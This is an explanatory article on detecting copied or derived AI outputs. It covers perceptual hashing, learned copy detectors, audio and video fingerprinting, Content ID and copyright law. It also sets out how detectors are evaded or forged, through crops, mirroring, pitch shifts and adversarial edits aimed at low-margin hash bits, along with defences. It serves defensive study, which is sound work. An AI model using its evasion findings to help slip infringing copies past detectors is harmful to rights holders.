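# Detecting copied and derived AI outputs: automated copyright enforcement, evasion, and what they show about monitoring AI outputs

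## What it means to detect a copied or derived AI output

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video, and are trained on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. Some of their output repeats that work almost exactly, and some borrows a character or a plot and changes the rest. Rights holders, from film studios to individual artists, use software to find such output, as do AI developers and the platforms where people post it. The software compares new material with a *reference work*, the protected work that someone wants to guard. It looks for *derived outputs*, which are AI outputs that take recognisable material from a reference work, whether or not a court would call them infringing. Other methods test the model itself to infer whether the developer trained it on a particular work.

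### Three questions

An artist who suspects an image generator of using her work could be asking any of three questions: whether a particular file is a copy of her work, whether an output takes recognisable material from it, or whether the developer trained the model on it. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that computer scientists and lawyers both confuse these questions, mostly by treating a model's ability to reproduce training data as if it settled whether anyone had infringed copyright.

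Suppose an illustrator draws a heron in a postman's coat and puts the drawing online. One person crops off the signature and reposts it. Another asks an image generator for the heron and gets it riding a bicycle, a pose the illustrator never drew. A third uses the same generator to make a picture of a tractor. The generator's developer has not published its training data, so we don't know whether it includes the drawing.

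| Item | A copy of the drawing? | Takes recognisable material from it? | Did the developer train on the drawing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped repost | Yes | Yes | The file has no bearing on this |
| Heron on a bicycle | No | Yes | Possibly; the image cannot settle it |
| Tractor | No | No | Possibly; the image gives no hint |

Software that looks for copies will normally miss the bicycle picture, because it compares images and not the things in them. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Yet anyone who knows the heron will recognise it on the bicycle. Haviv and colleagues show a real example of this, in which generated pictures are plainly Super Mario although, as far as they know, none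 of those pictures was in the training data.

The bicycle picture is also weak evidence of what the model was trained on. The user may have uploaded the drawing with the request or described the coat and beak in detail, or the training data may have included fan art but not the original. Conversely, an output can be good evidence of what was in the training data without containing anything copyrighted. Researchers have extracted phone numbers from language models, which is good evidence that the training text contained them, but phone numbers aren't protected by copyright.

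### The parts of a detector

Detectors for all three questions share a skeleton: a reference, a signal, a score, a threshold and an action. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write most of it down for images in one line. The detector declares a match when

s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

Here r is the reference image and q is the query, such as a newly uploaded picture. The function f turns each image into a signal, s scores how similar the two signals are, and τ is the threshold. Whoever runs the system then decides what action to take.

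Detectors differ mostly in f. To find copies, engineers use a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from a file so that altered copies get similar codes. For images, this is usually a perceptual hash. To find looser resemblance, they use an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar items close together. For the training question, they use a signal from the model, for example the probability that a language model assigns to the exact words of a passage. This is called membership inference.

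Content ID, YouTube's system, has all five parts. YouTube's *Using Content ID* describes how a copyright owner delivers a reference file, which the system compares with new uploads and older videos. When it finds a match, it applies the policy the owner chose in advance, which can be to block the video, track it or earn money from it. Owners also set much of the threshold, by specifying what length or percentage of the upload or the reference must match and whether sound alone is enough. They can send doubtful matches to a person for review. Two owners with the same evidence can therefore get quite different results, and a bad reference file will produce wrongful claims even if the matching is accurate.

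### Who runs one, and what they can see

The AI developer is in the best position because it has the user's request, the output, the model and the training data at the moment of generation, so in principle it can work on all three questions at once. EUIPO's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a briefing from the EU's intellectual property office, reports that developers compare generated content with possible sources, filter out duplicates of existing material, and rewrite or block prompts. These measures happen inside the company, and the briefing describes generative AI as close to a black box for everyone else.

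A platform can compare an uploaded file with its library of references, but it usually doesn't know what prompt produced the file, and it has no access to another company's training data. Its library also has gaps. YouTube limits Content ID to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that its users frequently upload, so the illustrator with one heron image would probably not qualify.

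Rights holders on the open web see only what other people have published. They can run an image search, which Ofcom describes as looking up the picture's hash in a database of hashes from pages the search engine has visited. They can also prompt a public model and examine its output. Large owners hire firms whose automated searches vary in precision. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, and many of the addresses were not in Google's index to begin with.

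None of this gives an outsider the training data. The direct way to get it is a lawsuit, and anyone without a film studio's legal budget has to infer what the data contains. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, and on September 29, 2026 a magistrate judge approved the terms on which it must hand over its datasets. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that Midjourney has to identify every place where it stores the images and videos that trained versions 4 to 8 and its video model. It must then copy everything, captions included, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. Settling this procedure took ten months after Midjourney chose, in November 2025,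 to answer the studios by producing data.

### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of actual copies, or of works that were in the training data, that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it flags. In *Uncertain Boundaries*, a survey of the field, Dzuong, Wang and Zhang (2024) report an image detector with a true-positive rate of 88.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were copies, a detector with these rates would catch about 89 of them and also flag about 277 of the 9,900 innocent files, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

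Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more copies through. Some researchers choose the false-positive rate first and derive the threshold from it. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measures how similar works by different human artists are to their nearest neighbours and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those similarities, so about one human work in a hundred exceeds it. If five AI images in a hundred exceed it, the model is producing close resemblances more often than people do. The paper checks images one by one because a model whose output is 99% original and 1% near-copies looks fine on average.

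The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two real copies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two innocent files score 0.6 and 0.2. The copy scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a copy with an innocent file, so the AUC is 0.75. Dzuong and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.9995 for a method that tests whether GPT-2, an early language model, trained on a given text. That figure is less informative than it looks because people use a detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold.

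An error rate that is negligible for one comparison can be a serious problem when a system checks each file against a large library. The *pair-level false-match rate*, p, is the probability that one comparison between an unrelated file and a registered work gives a match. If the comparisons are independent, a file unrelated to any of the N works in a library has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N of matching at least one of them. If p is one in a million, that probability is about 1% for a library of 10,000 works and about 63% for a library of a million.

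All of these figures apply only when nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Evasion* means changing material so that a detector misses it, and *forgery* means changing unrelated material so that a detector wrongly matches it to a reference work. How easy either one is depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the detector, including its threshold, while a *black-box* attacker can't see its internals and has to work by trial or practise on a similar system. Sun and colleagues attacked eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks. With no defence in place, the average evasion attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with white-box knowledge and 20.6% of the time without it. A better black-box attack than the ones they tried would raise the lower figure.

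### Why a similarity score is not a legal finding

Some technical papers define infringement by similarity alone. *AMCR* (2025), which proposes a way to assess image generators, concludes that infringement has occurred whenever the similarity score between a generated image and a protected one exceeds a set threshold. But according to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a copyright holder in the United States must prove copying by showing both substantial similarity and access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original. The tests for substantial similarity are vague and vary between jurisdictions.

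The similarity must also involve protected material. Copyright protects expression, but not ideas, facts or the stock elements of a genre. For example, it protects Mario but not the idea of a video-game plumber. US courts filter out the unprotected material and compare what remains. Haviv and colleagues describe protection as ranging from thin to thick. A news report that mostly conveys facts has thin protection, so only near-verbatim copying infringes it. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, so a rewrite can infringe without sharing a sentence with the original. The same similarity score can therefore indicate infringement for one work but not for another.

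Recent cases fall on both sides of that line. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs go forward. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he thought a jury could find outputs about George R.R. Martin's work substantially similar to it because they took its setting, plot and characters. He contrasted them with outputs in an earlier case that only summarised the facts in news articles. He left open whether fair use, the main US exception to copyright, would excuse the outputs about Martin's work. In another case, the artist Robert Santora accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to imitate his covers for Sandra Brown's novels. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* observes that striking couples and flowing fabrics are everywhere in that genre. In July 2026 a judge dismissed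 Santora's claims, at least for now, because he had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

Even actual copying may not be enough for a copyright claim to succeed. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) covers a dispute between two human novelists in which the court assumed, for the sake of argument, both access and the kind of similarity that points to copying. The claimant still lost because the similarities between the books were common tropes.

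A file also doesn't show whether a copy is licensed or covered by a copyright exception. A licensed copy and a pirated copy of the same picture have the same fingerprint. In a long-running German case about a sample from the track "Metall auf Metall", the sample's presence is clear without a detector. European IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) explains that the German courts must now decide whether the new track counts as pastiche, which depends on whether it sets up a recognisable creative dialogue with the old one.

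Researchers have tried to bring similarity scores and the law closer together. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate similarity on ten scales that draw on EU copyright doctrine and the study of narrative. The ratings were reliable when similarity was very high or very low, but less so in between, where the litigated cases fall. The researchers also invented the test pairs themselves, and they claim only that the measurement is stable, not that it is legally valid. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) instead propose changing the law so that an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. This would merge the question of whether an output resembles a work with the question of whether the system was trained on it, and applying it to the heron on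 the bicycle would require the developer's records.

### Detection and evasion

Once a detector is in use, the people it targets work out what it reacts to and alter their material. When the operator responds with a new signal or a different threshold, they adjust again.

Platforms faced this problem with ordinary uploads long before generative AI. Content ID made over 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, and 2.5 billion in all of 2025, according to Van der Sar's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026). European law came to rely on such filters. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the rule that makes platforms liable for their users' uploads, and The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that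 the judges saw no valid alternative to automatic filtering at the time. The court also warned against filters that cannot adequately tell lawful content from unlawful, a hard condition to meet for software that only measures similarity. Meanwhile, users kept adapting. Dzuong and colleagues describe pirated live streams of basketball games where viewers used the chat to ask the streamer to change the title so that the league would not notice. Researchers then built a detector that used those chat messages as evidence, and it classified 86% of the basketball streams correctly.

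Those users all had to start from the original recording and disguise it, but someone with an image generator can ask for the heron on a bicycle and get a file that was never a copy of anything in the reference library.

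## Recognising a copy with perceptual hashes and fingerprints

A byte-for-byte comparison would not match the heron drawing to the repost with its signature cropped off, even though the repost began as a copy. An ordinary cryptographic hash, the kind of code that confirms a download arrived intact, would also miss the match, because changing one bit of a file changes the whole code. A perceptual hash has to stay nearly the same after ordinary edits and still be quite different for any other picture.

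PDQ is a well-documented perceptual hash that Facebook, now Meta, released in 2019 along with a companion for video. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that PDQ draws heavily on an older hash called pHash, although the company wrote PDQ from scratch. It also explains that companies and non-profits can share hashes more easily than files.

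### From picture to 256 bits

PDQ starts by converting the picture's colour to brightness and averaging the result down to a grid of 64 by 64 values, which looks like a small, blurred, grey thumbnail. *gopdq* (2026), a version of PDQ in the Go programming language, advises shrinking large photographs to at most 512 pixels a side first, because the averaging is very slow on big files.

PDQ then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the thumbnail as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns have one broad band of light and one of dark, and others have dozens of narrow stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number whose size gives the pattern's strength and whose sign determines which parts are light and which are dark. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of coefficients for the broadest patterns and drops the rest.

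That leaves 256 coefficients, and PDQ turns each into one bit, which is 1 if the coefficient is above the median of the 256 and 0 otherwise. With only four coefficients, 9, −2, 4 and −7, the median would be 1 and the hash would be 1010. Compression might change them to 8.6, −2.3, 4.1 and −6.8 without changing the hash. A bit flips only when its coefficient crosses the median, so a small change to the picture flips only the few bits whose coefficients were already close to it. PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for a picture with little detail, such as a frame of plain sky.

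To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ.

### How many bits may differ

If two pictures have nothing to do with each other, a bit of one hash should agree with the same bit of the other about as often as two coin tosses agree. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, use this assumption to calculate the false-positive rate of a hash of their own. For PDQ's 256 bits, the number of differing bits would follow a binomial distribution with

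mean = 256 × ½ = 128

standard deviation = √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

A common threshold is 31 differing bits. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), for example, uses it to compare video frames with PDQ. This threshold is twelve standard deviations below the mean for unrelated codes, and the chance that two such codes differ by so few bits is about 1 in 10^37. PDQ's bits are not quite independent, because cutting at the median makes half of them 1, but this hardly changes the spread.

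Real photographs fit the model well, except at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of different pictures from the photo site Flickr and found a mean distance of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, whereas under coin tossing the closest of 50 million pairs would differ in around 84. They had removed only exact duplicate files, so that pair was most likely two versions of nearly the same picture. Chance matches are negligible at a threshold of 31 bits, so the remaining matches are between pictures with some real similarity.

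McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each one with its original. Converted to bits, PDQ's average distances were:

| Alteration | Average number of bits that changed |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| 96-pixel Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Logo and web address in a corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% off every side | 83 |
| 30-pixel black border | 101 |
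| Mirroring | 127 |

Compression barely changes the hash because it mostly removes fine detail, which PDQ discards anyway. Resizing has little effect because PDQ shrinks every picture before hashing it. Adding a logo is a borderline case. The average distance is below 31, but the distances vary so much that many of these copies would escape detection.

Mirroring a picture flips about 128 of the 256 bits in its hash, so the copy looks unrelated to the original when the hashes are compared. Half of the wave patterns are symmetrical, so reflection leaves their coefficients unchanged. In the other half, reflection swaps light and dark, which reverses the sign of the coefficients. Because the median is close to zero, nearly all of those bits flip. Software can solve this with little computation by trying all eight combinations of mirroring and quarter turns.

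Cropping has no such remedy. As Singhi and colleagues explain, it misaligns the blocks that the hash relies on. The remaining picture fills the whole 64 by 64 grid, so everything in it moves and grows relative to the wave patterns. If the person who reposted the heron trimmed 5% off every side to remove the signature, PDQ would normally miss the copy at a threshold of 31. Raising the threshold to 83 would catch about half of such crops. Under the coin-tossing model, this would still give only about one false match in 100 million comparisons, but it would also match many more similar-looking pictures that are not copies.

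### Learning what a copy looks like

Engineers can train a neural network on copies instead of designing a hash by hand. One such network is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). Its developers heavily altered ordinary pictures and trained the network to give versions of the same picture similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones. The software then compares embeddings by the angle between them rather than by counting differing bits.

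The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge was a contest to find altered copies among a million reference images. In its descriptor track, each picture gets one embedding. The winner of that track trained a network in a similar way but contrasted each picture with a very large store of others. The winner also corrected each finished embedding by subtracting nearby embeddings of unrelated pictures.

DINOv2, also from Meta, is a general-purpose network that wasn't trained specifically to find copies. Its developers trained it to give a picture much the same embedding after cropping or a change of colour, which helps with finding altered copies. But its embeddings describe what a picture shows, so two different photographs of the same teapot could have similar embeddings. Ofcom's point that hashing compares images and not the things they depict is therefore only partly true of DINOv2.

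Cost is little reason to prefer a hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to fingerprint a million images costs about $1.29 with PDQ, $0.66 with the smaller version of DINOv2 and $2.81 with the challenge winner. Storage differs more, since PDQ takes 32 bytes per image and the smaller DINOv2 takes about 1,500.

### Which copies each method finds

The most useful comparison of these methods is a benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, published in October 2026. They work for a company that makes software for tracing the origin of media files, but it made none of the methods they tested. For images, they built a library of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, of which 5,000 were registered originals and the rest were distractors. They altered 2,000 of the originals in 35 ways each, from compression and rotation to captions and fake screenshots. The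 benchmark has 79 types of alteration in total, including 20 for audio and 24 for video.

The thresholds come from photographs outside the library that went through the same alterations. Half of these were used to find the score at which one comparison in ten million gives a false match, and the other half to check the result. At that rate, about one unrelated picture in a hundred would produce a false match somewhere in this library. A copy counts as found only if the method ranks the true original first and the score passes the threshold.

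| Method | True original ranked first | Ranked first and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also trying mirrored and turned versions | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B (the larger version tested) | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| 2021 challenge winner | 91.9% | 75.5% |

The percentages give all 35 alterations equal weight, and PDQ's score is largely an average of near-perfect results on some alterations and zeros on others, so the percentages don't show that PDQ misses half of all copies in practice. On a site where people mostly re-save and shrink pictures, it would find nearly all copies.

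Every method recognises almost every copy that has been compressed, rescaled or changed in brightness or colour. These alterations don't change the picture's layout, which is most of what a hash records. The learned methods also shrink the picture before they process it, and SSCD's developers included similar alterations in its training.

The methods differ widely in how well they handle geometric edits. When the researchers cropped each picture to the central 70% of each side, about half its area, PDQ never ranked the true original first. DINOv2-S, the smaller version, ranked it first for 91% of the pictures, and SSCD for 98%. PDQ also scored zero after a rotation of 15 degrees. DINOv2-S and SSCD do better because they are trained to give a picture and its crop similar embeddings, so they cannot depend on where things are in the frame.

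Nearly every method fails when the work is inside a larger picture. The researchers pasted originals onto another photograph at half size, and the best method, the challenge winner, ranked the right original first 58% of the time. When they placed the originals in a screenshot template, the best result was 18%. The hashes found none in either test. All of these methods compute one code for the whole frame, so when the work fills only a quarter of it, most of the code describes something else. Software can instead match many small features between two pictures, which is the standard way to confirm a partial copy. But the benchmark used this only to check candidates that the whole-picture code had already found, so it could not find works that the code had missed.

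Replacing part of a picture causes a milder version of the problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues changed between 1% and 25% of an image by pasting in other material, painting over a region with a neural network, or making similar edits. SSCD still ranked the original first for 98% of the edited images. But when an edit covered a quarter of the picture, the score passed the threshold only 33% of the time, compared with 99% for the smallest edits.

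The same gap appears in the table, where DINOv2-B ranks the right original first for 87.2% of altered copies but can flag only 65.0% as matches. A person who checked the top result for each suspicious upload would therefore find many copies that an automatic system has to let through. The value of this review depends on how many uploads there are and who pays the reviewer.

Near-copies force the thresholds up. Sellers on Amazon reuse photographs and designs, so the researchers removed 6,015 duplicates and near-duplicates from the distractors before scoring anything. Without this cleaning, the strict threshold would have cut PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 21.4% and the challenge winner's from 75.5% to 21.2%, erasing the winner's advantage. Even in the cleaned library, two 64-bit hashing methods gave identical codes to pictures that should not match, and did so more than once per 100 million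 comparisons. If each bit were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 18 quintillion comparisons. A false-positive rate calculated from the number of bits alone is therefore not very reliable. Singhi and colleagues calculated theirs that way for a 96-bit hash built on DINOv2. In the benchmark, with thresholds set from real pictures, that hash found 23.7% of the altered copies.

Whether matching a near-copy is an error also depends on what the operator wants. The researchers tested the methods on recoloured or re-mounted versions of registered photographs, using a looser threshold. SSCD declared a match in 139 of 216 tests and PDQ in 31. If someone posts the heron in a red coat instead of a blue one, the illustrator would want a match, but a shop that sells the same phone case in two colours would want the two treated as different images, as PDQ usually did.

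These results are a limited guide to art and film, because product photographs tend to have white backgrounds and repeated designs. The researchers found the same ranking when they repeated the test on part of the challenge's own dataset, but there the specialised copy detectors were much further ahead of DINOv2. They attribute the larger lead to the dataset's makers having altered the pictures with the same software that helped train those detectors. Licensing also limits commercial use. The training data for SSCD and the challenge winner was licensed for non-commercial use only, so a company that wants to stay within the licence would have to train its own version.

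### Recognising sound

Software can recognise a recording by gathering evidence from many short pieces of it. One well-established method measures how loud each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the spectral peaks, which are the points louder than those around them. It then pairs nearby peaks and stores each pair as a short code made from the two frequencies and the time between them.

When a new recording arrives, the software looks up its codes in the library. A few will match by accident, at scattered times. If the recording is a copy, many codes match the same track and imply the same starting point, such as 42 seconds into the song. The score is the number of matching codes that share a starting point. Background noise adds peaks and hides some of the weaker ones, but the strongest usually survive, and a fraction of the codes is enough to identify the track.

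The benchmark tested this approach with a program called audfprint, alongside three others. Chromaprint records how the energy in different frequency bands changes from moment to moment. NMFP is a neural network that computes an embedding for each second of music. CLAP is also a neural network, but its embeddings describe what a sound is like rather than identifying the recording. The library held 6,350 clips of music and speech. There were fewer unrelated clips for calibration than there were for images, so the final row of the table uses a looser threshold, at which 1% of unrelated clips should match something.

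| Test | Chromaprint | audfprint | NMFP | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second excerpt of music, right track first | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Simulated re-recording, right track first | 45% | 85% | 100% | 23% |
| Pitch raised by two semitones, right track first | 1% | 7% | 6% | 91% |
| All alterations, right track first and above the threshold | 70.4% | 66.0% | 86.2% | 38.6% |

The three systems that recognise a particular recording fail almost completely when the pitch changes. Raising the pitch moves every peak to a new frequency, so the codes no longer match, even though a listener would still recognise the song. This barely affects CLAP, because a song two semitones higher is still the same sort of song. But with moderately loud noise, CLAP finds the right track only 17% of the time. When other music plays just as loudly over the recording, audfprint still finds 88% of the tracks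 and NMFP 91%, while Chromaprint falls to 27%.

Changing the threshold would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from what each system measures. A fingerprint of exact frequencies can identify one recording under a lot of noise, but a change of pitch alters those frequencies and breaks the match. CLAP is less precise, and its low score in the final row suggests that it confuses different tracks of the same sort. A service could run both kinds of system, but it would then have to decide what to do when only CLAP reports a match. NMFP's lead may also be overstated, because its developers trained it on music from the archive that supplied the benchmark's tracks, and Kazempourradi and colleagues could not rule out an overlap.

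### Video and Content ID

Video systems mostly reuse the image methods frame by frame. Meta offers two systems built on PDQ. vPDQ matches videos by how many similar frames they share, while TMK+PDQF combines information from all the frames into a single 256-kilobyte signature that also reflects their order. Another method is to average the SSCD or DINOv2 embeddings of sampled frames.

These weaknesses carry over to video. Researchers tested a library of 443 five-second clips. When they cropped the frame to half its width and height, vPDQ found none of the originals, TMK+PDQF found 2%, and averaged SSCD embeddings found 98%. When they shrank a clip to half size and placed it in a corner of another video, no method found more than 20%. Across all the alterations, however, TMK+PDQF detected 63.1% of copies above its threshold, while averaged SSCD detected 54.3%. Clips from the same film have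 similar averages, so SSCD needs a stricter threshold. These figures are rough because the thresholds came from only 20 unrelated clips, and the methods matched between 3% and 7% of unrelated material instead of the intended 1%.

Content ID is missing from these comparisons because the researchers tested only software that anyone can obtain. YouTube has not published how Content ID computes its fingerprints, but the matching rules that copyright owners can set allow some inferences. Owners can require a minimum match length, so the system must locate where a match starts and stops. They can also accept a match on sound alone, so it must score sound separately from pictures. Both features suggest that it lines up short pieces in time, as audfprint and Chromaprint do. A single code for the whole file would be a poor choice, since the ISCC Audio-Code, an international standard that works this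 way, found only 10% of five-second excerpts in the benchmark.

YouTube has not disclosed whether Content ID's fingerprints come from spectral peaks, neural networks or a mixture, or how much cropping or pitch change they tolerate. Uploaders can find those limits by experiment, because YouTube notifies them of claims.

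## How matching is evaded and how defenders reply

Someone who tests Content ID's limits with trial uploads is looking for a change that viewers will barely notice and the system will miss. Sun and colleagues define this kind of evasion precisely. Let M(r, q) be 1 if the detector matches a query q to a reference r, and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker starts from a copy q and looks for an altered version q′ with

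M(r, q) = 1, M(r, q′) = 0 and ‖q′ − q‖ ≤ ε

The detector catches the unaltered copy but misses it after the change. The bars denote the size of the change, which can be at most ε, the attacker's budget.

An ordinary image file stores three colour values for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a grey level. Some researchers measure an edit by the largest change to any one value, counted in grey levels. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both measures only roughly approximate how much a person notices. Trimming the edges of the heron drawing changes nearly every value, but a person would still recognise the picture. Researchers therefore test crops and rotations separately from small changes to pixel values.

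### Why surviving ordinary edits is not enough

Compression and resizing raise some of the values used to compute a hash and lower others, and most of these changes cancel out. An attacker targeting the detector can choose changes that reinforce each other.

Suppose one of those numbers is the sum of 4,096 brightness values, the number in PDQ's 64 by 64 thumbnail, and each value changes by one grey level. The sum typically moves by √4096 = 64 if the directions are random, but by 4,096, or 64 times as far, if every value moves the same way. PDQ's coefficients are weighted sums and a neural network is far more complicated, but both have a similar gap between the effects of a random change and a chosen one.

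The attacker can also choose which bits to flip. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured each bit's margin, the distance between its coefficient and the median, in PDQ and the older pHash. A few coefficients are large and most are small, so most bits have small margins. Compression spreads its effect over all the bits, but an attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change on those with small margins. The attacks flipped more bits in pictures where these low-margin bits had smaller margins, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for PDQ and 0.87 for pHash.

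Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, judged three older hashes, PDQ, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, markedly robust, and suggested adding random changes to the hashes to make them more robust. However, earlier researchers had evaded PDQ and PhotoDNA without access to their internals. Their successful attacks are stronger evidence because they prove that a weakness exists, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor.

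### What the attacks achieved

Kazempourradi and colleagues included attacks on detectors in their October 2026 benchmark. In each test they altered 100 registered product photographs and ran the real detector on the finished files. When they had full knowledge of the detector, they evaded every learned image method they attacked, on every photograph, with changes too faint to see. These methods included SSCD, DINOv2 and the winner of the 2021 challenge, which had done best on ordinary copies.

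PDQ was harder to evade. Its bits jump between 0 and 1, so they don't indicate which way to change a pixel, and the researchers had to use a smooth approximation of the hash. They evaded PDQ on 22% of the photographs with the smallest of their four budgets and on 97% with the third.

The researchers developed their black-box attacks on images against three networks, including a DINOv2 and an SSCD. The resulting images evaded every version of DINOv2, but only 10% evaded the challenge winner and none evaded PDQ. They also evaded SSCD, but this is weak evidence because SSCD was one of the networks used to develop the attacks. A copy altered to evade one family of detectors may therefore still match in another, provided the attacker doesn't know which families the operator uses.

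Sun and colleagues gave their black-box attacker more help by showing it the similarity score after each attempt, so it could adjust the picture. These attacks evaded SSCD 73.1% of the time and NeuralHash 35.2%. A platform that reveals only whether a file matched gives an attacker less information.

Attacks on audio and video had similar results. With full knowledge of the matching systems, Kazempourradi and colleagues evaded CLAP on all 60 tracks they tried and the neural video methods on all 30 clips, but the hash-based video systems still matched every altered clip. Most of those hash-based systems fail to match a clip after a light crop, just as Chromaprint and audfprint fail to match a track after a slight change of pitch. No video method withstood both a light crop and a full-knowledge attack.

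Forgery, which means making an unrelated picture match a chosen reference, could lead to a wrongful claim against an innocent uploader, but it is harder than evasion. PDQ gives each picture a 256-bit hash, and a common threshold treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by at most 31 bits. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, so an evader has to flip at least 32 bits and can pick any of the 256. An unrelated picture's hash differs by about 128 bits, so a forger has to flip at least 97 of those particular bits. In the benchmark, a forgery counted only if the chosen reference became the best match in the library. At most 6% of forgeries against PDQ succeeded, and only with changes large enough to degrade the picture.

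The best copy detectors were the easiest to fool with forgeries. With one of the smaller budgets, 87% of forgeries succeeded against the challenge winner and 60% against SSCD. Doubling the budget raised these rates to 100% and 97%, compared with 36% for DINOv2.

The researchers attribute this to smoothness. Training makes a copy detector's score change gradually as a picture changes, so that altered copies still match. Because the score changes gradually, an attacker can start from an unrelated picture, calculate which small change brings it slightly closer to the target, make that change, and repeat. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure smoothness, and it doesn't explain why DINOv2 was just as easy to evade but much harder to forge a match against.

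Singhi and colleagues propose to prevent forgery by encrypting the library so that nobody can read the registered hashes. This could protect private pictures, but it would do little for a published drawing, because a forger can compute the hash from the drawing itself if the hashing software is public.

### Training and certifying tougher hashes

Defenders can respond to evasion by attacking the detector during training and correcting it each time. Singhi and colleagues trained DINOHash, their 96-bit hash built on DINOv2, this way and wrote that the training made evasion extremely difficult even for someone with the complete model. Sun and colleagues later evaded DINOHash in 100% of their white-box attempts. They allowed larger changes than the 8 grey levels per colour value that Singhi and colleagues describe as the usual limit, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But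 training a network against some attacks may not protect it from stronger ones.

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) can prove that a hash resists evasion by calculating the range of outputs that all permitted alterations could produce, rather than testing alterations one at a time. In a toy example, the input lies between −1 and 2, and the network doubles it, sets negative values to zero, and then multiplies by 3 and by 4. The range goes from [−1, 2] to [−2, 4], then to [0, 4], [0, 12] and [0, 48]. If the final range lies entirely within the matching threshold, no permitted alteration can evade the hash. These ranges widen quickly, so *CertPHash* trains its network to keep them narrow while it learns to imitate an existing hash such as PDQ.

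Yang and colleagues tested pictures no larger than 64 pixels a side and report certifying 100% of them against evasion by changes of up to 8 grey levels per colour value. A network with ordinary adversarial training reached 0.01%. They also certified 95% against forgery, but that rate excludes pictures whose codes already matched before any attack.

CertPHash's main problem, at least in the version that imitates PDQ, is that it matches unrelated pictures. Jiang and colleagues measured how much information its bits carry. A bit that is 1 for half of all pictures carries one full bit of information, as PDQ's bits do. CertPHash's carried 0.50 or 0.43, depending on the training. If each bit were the same for 89% of pictures, it would carry 0.50, and two unrelated pictures would differ in about 50 of the 256 bits instead of 128. This probably helps explain why the hash matched all 2,000 unrelated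 pairs that Sun and colleagues tried when they allowed a fifth of the bits to differ.

Both criticisms come from teams that share members and propose their own defences. The hash might also work with a stricter threshold. In its developers' tests with ordinary edits, CertPHash had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for PDQ, but an AUC is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold.

Jiang and colleagues propose a cheaper repair called RD-PHash, which takes fewer than ten lines of code. It keeps the coefficients of PDQ or pHash but mixes them before thresholding, using a fixed random rotation, so that each new coefficient blends all the old ones. The rotation leaves the sum of the squares unchanged and, on average over all possible rotations, gives each of the m new coefficients an equal share:

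E[z̃ᵢ²] = (z₁² + … + zₘ²) / m

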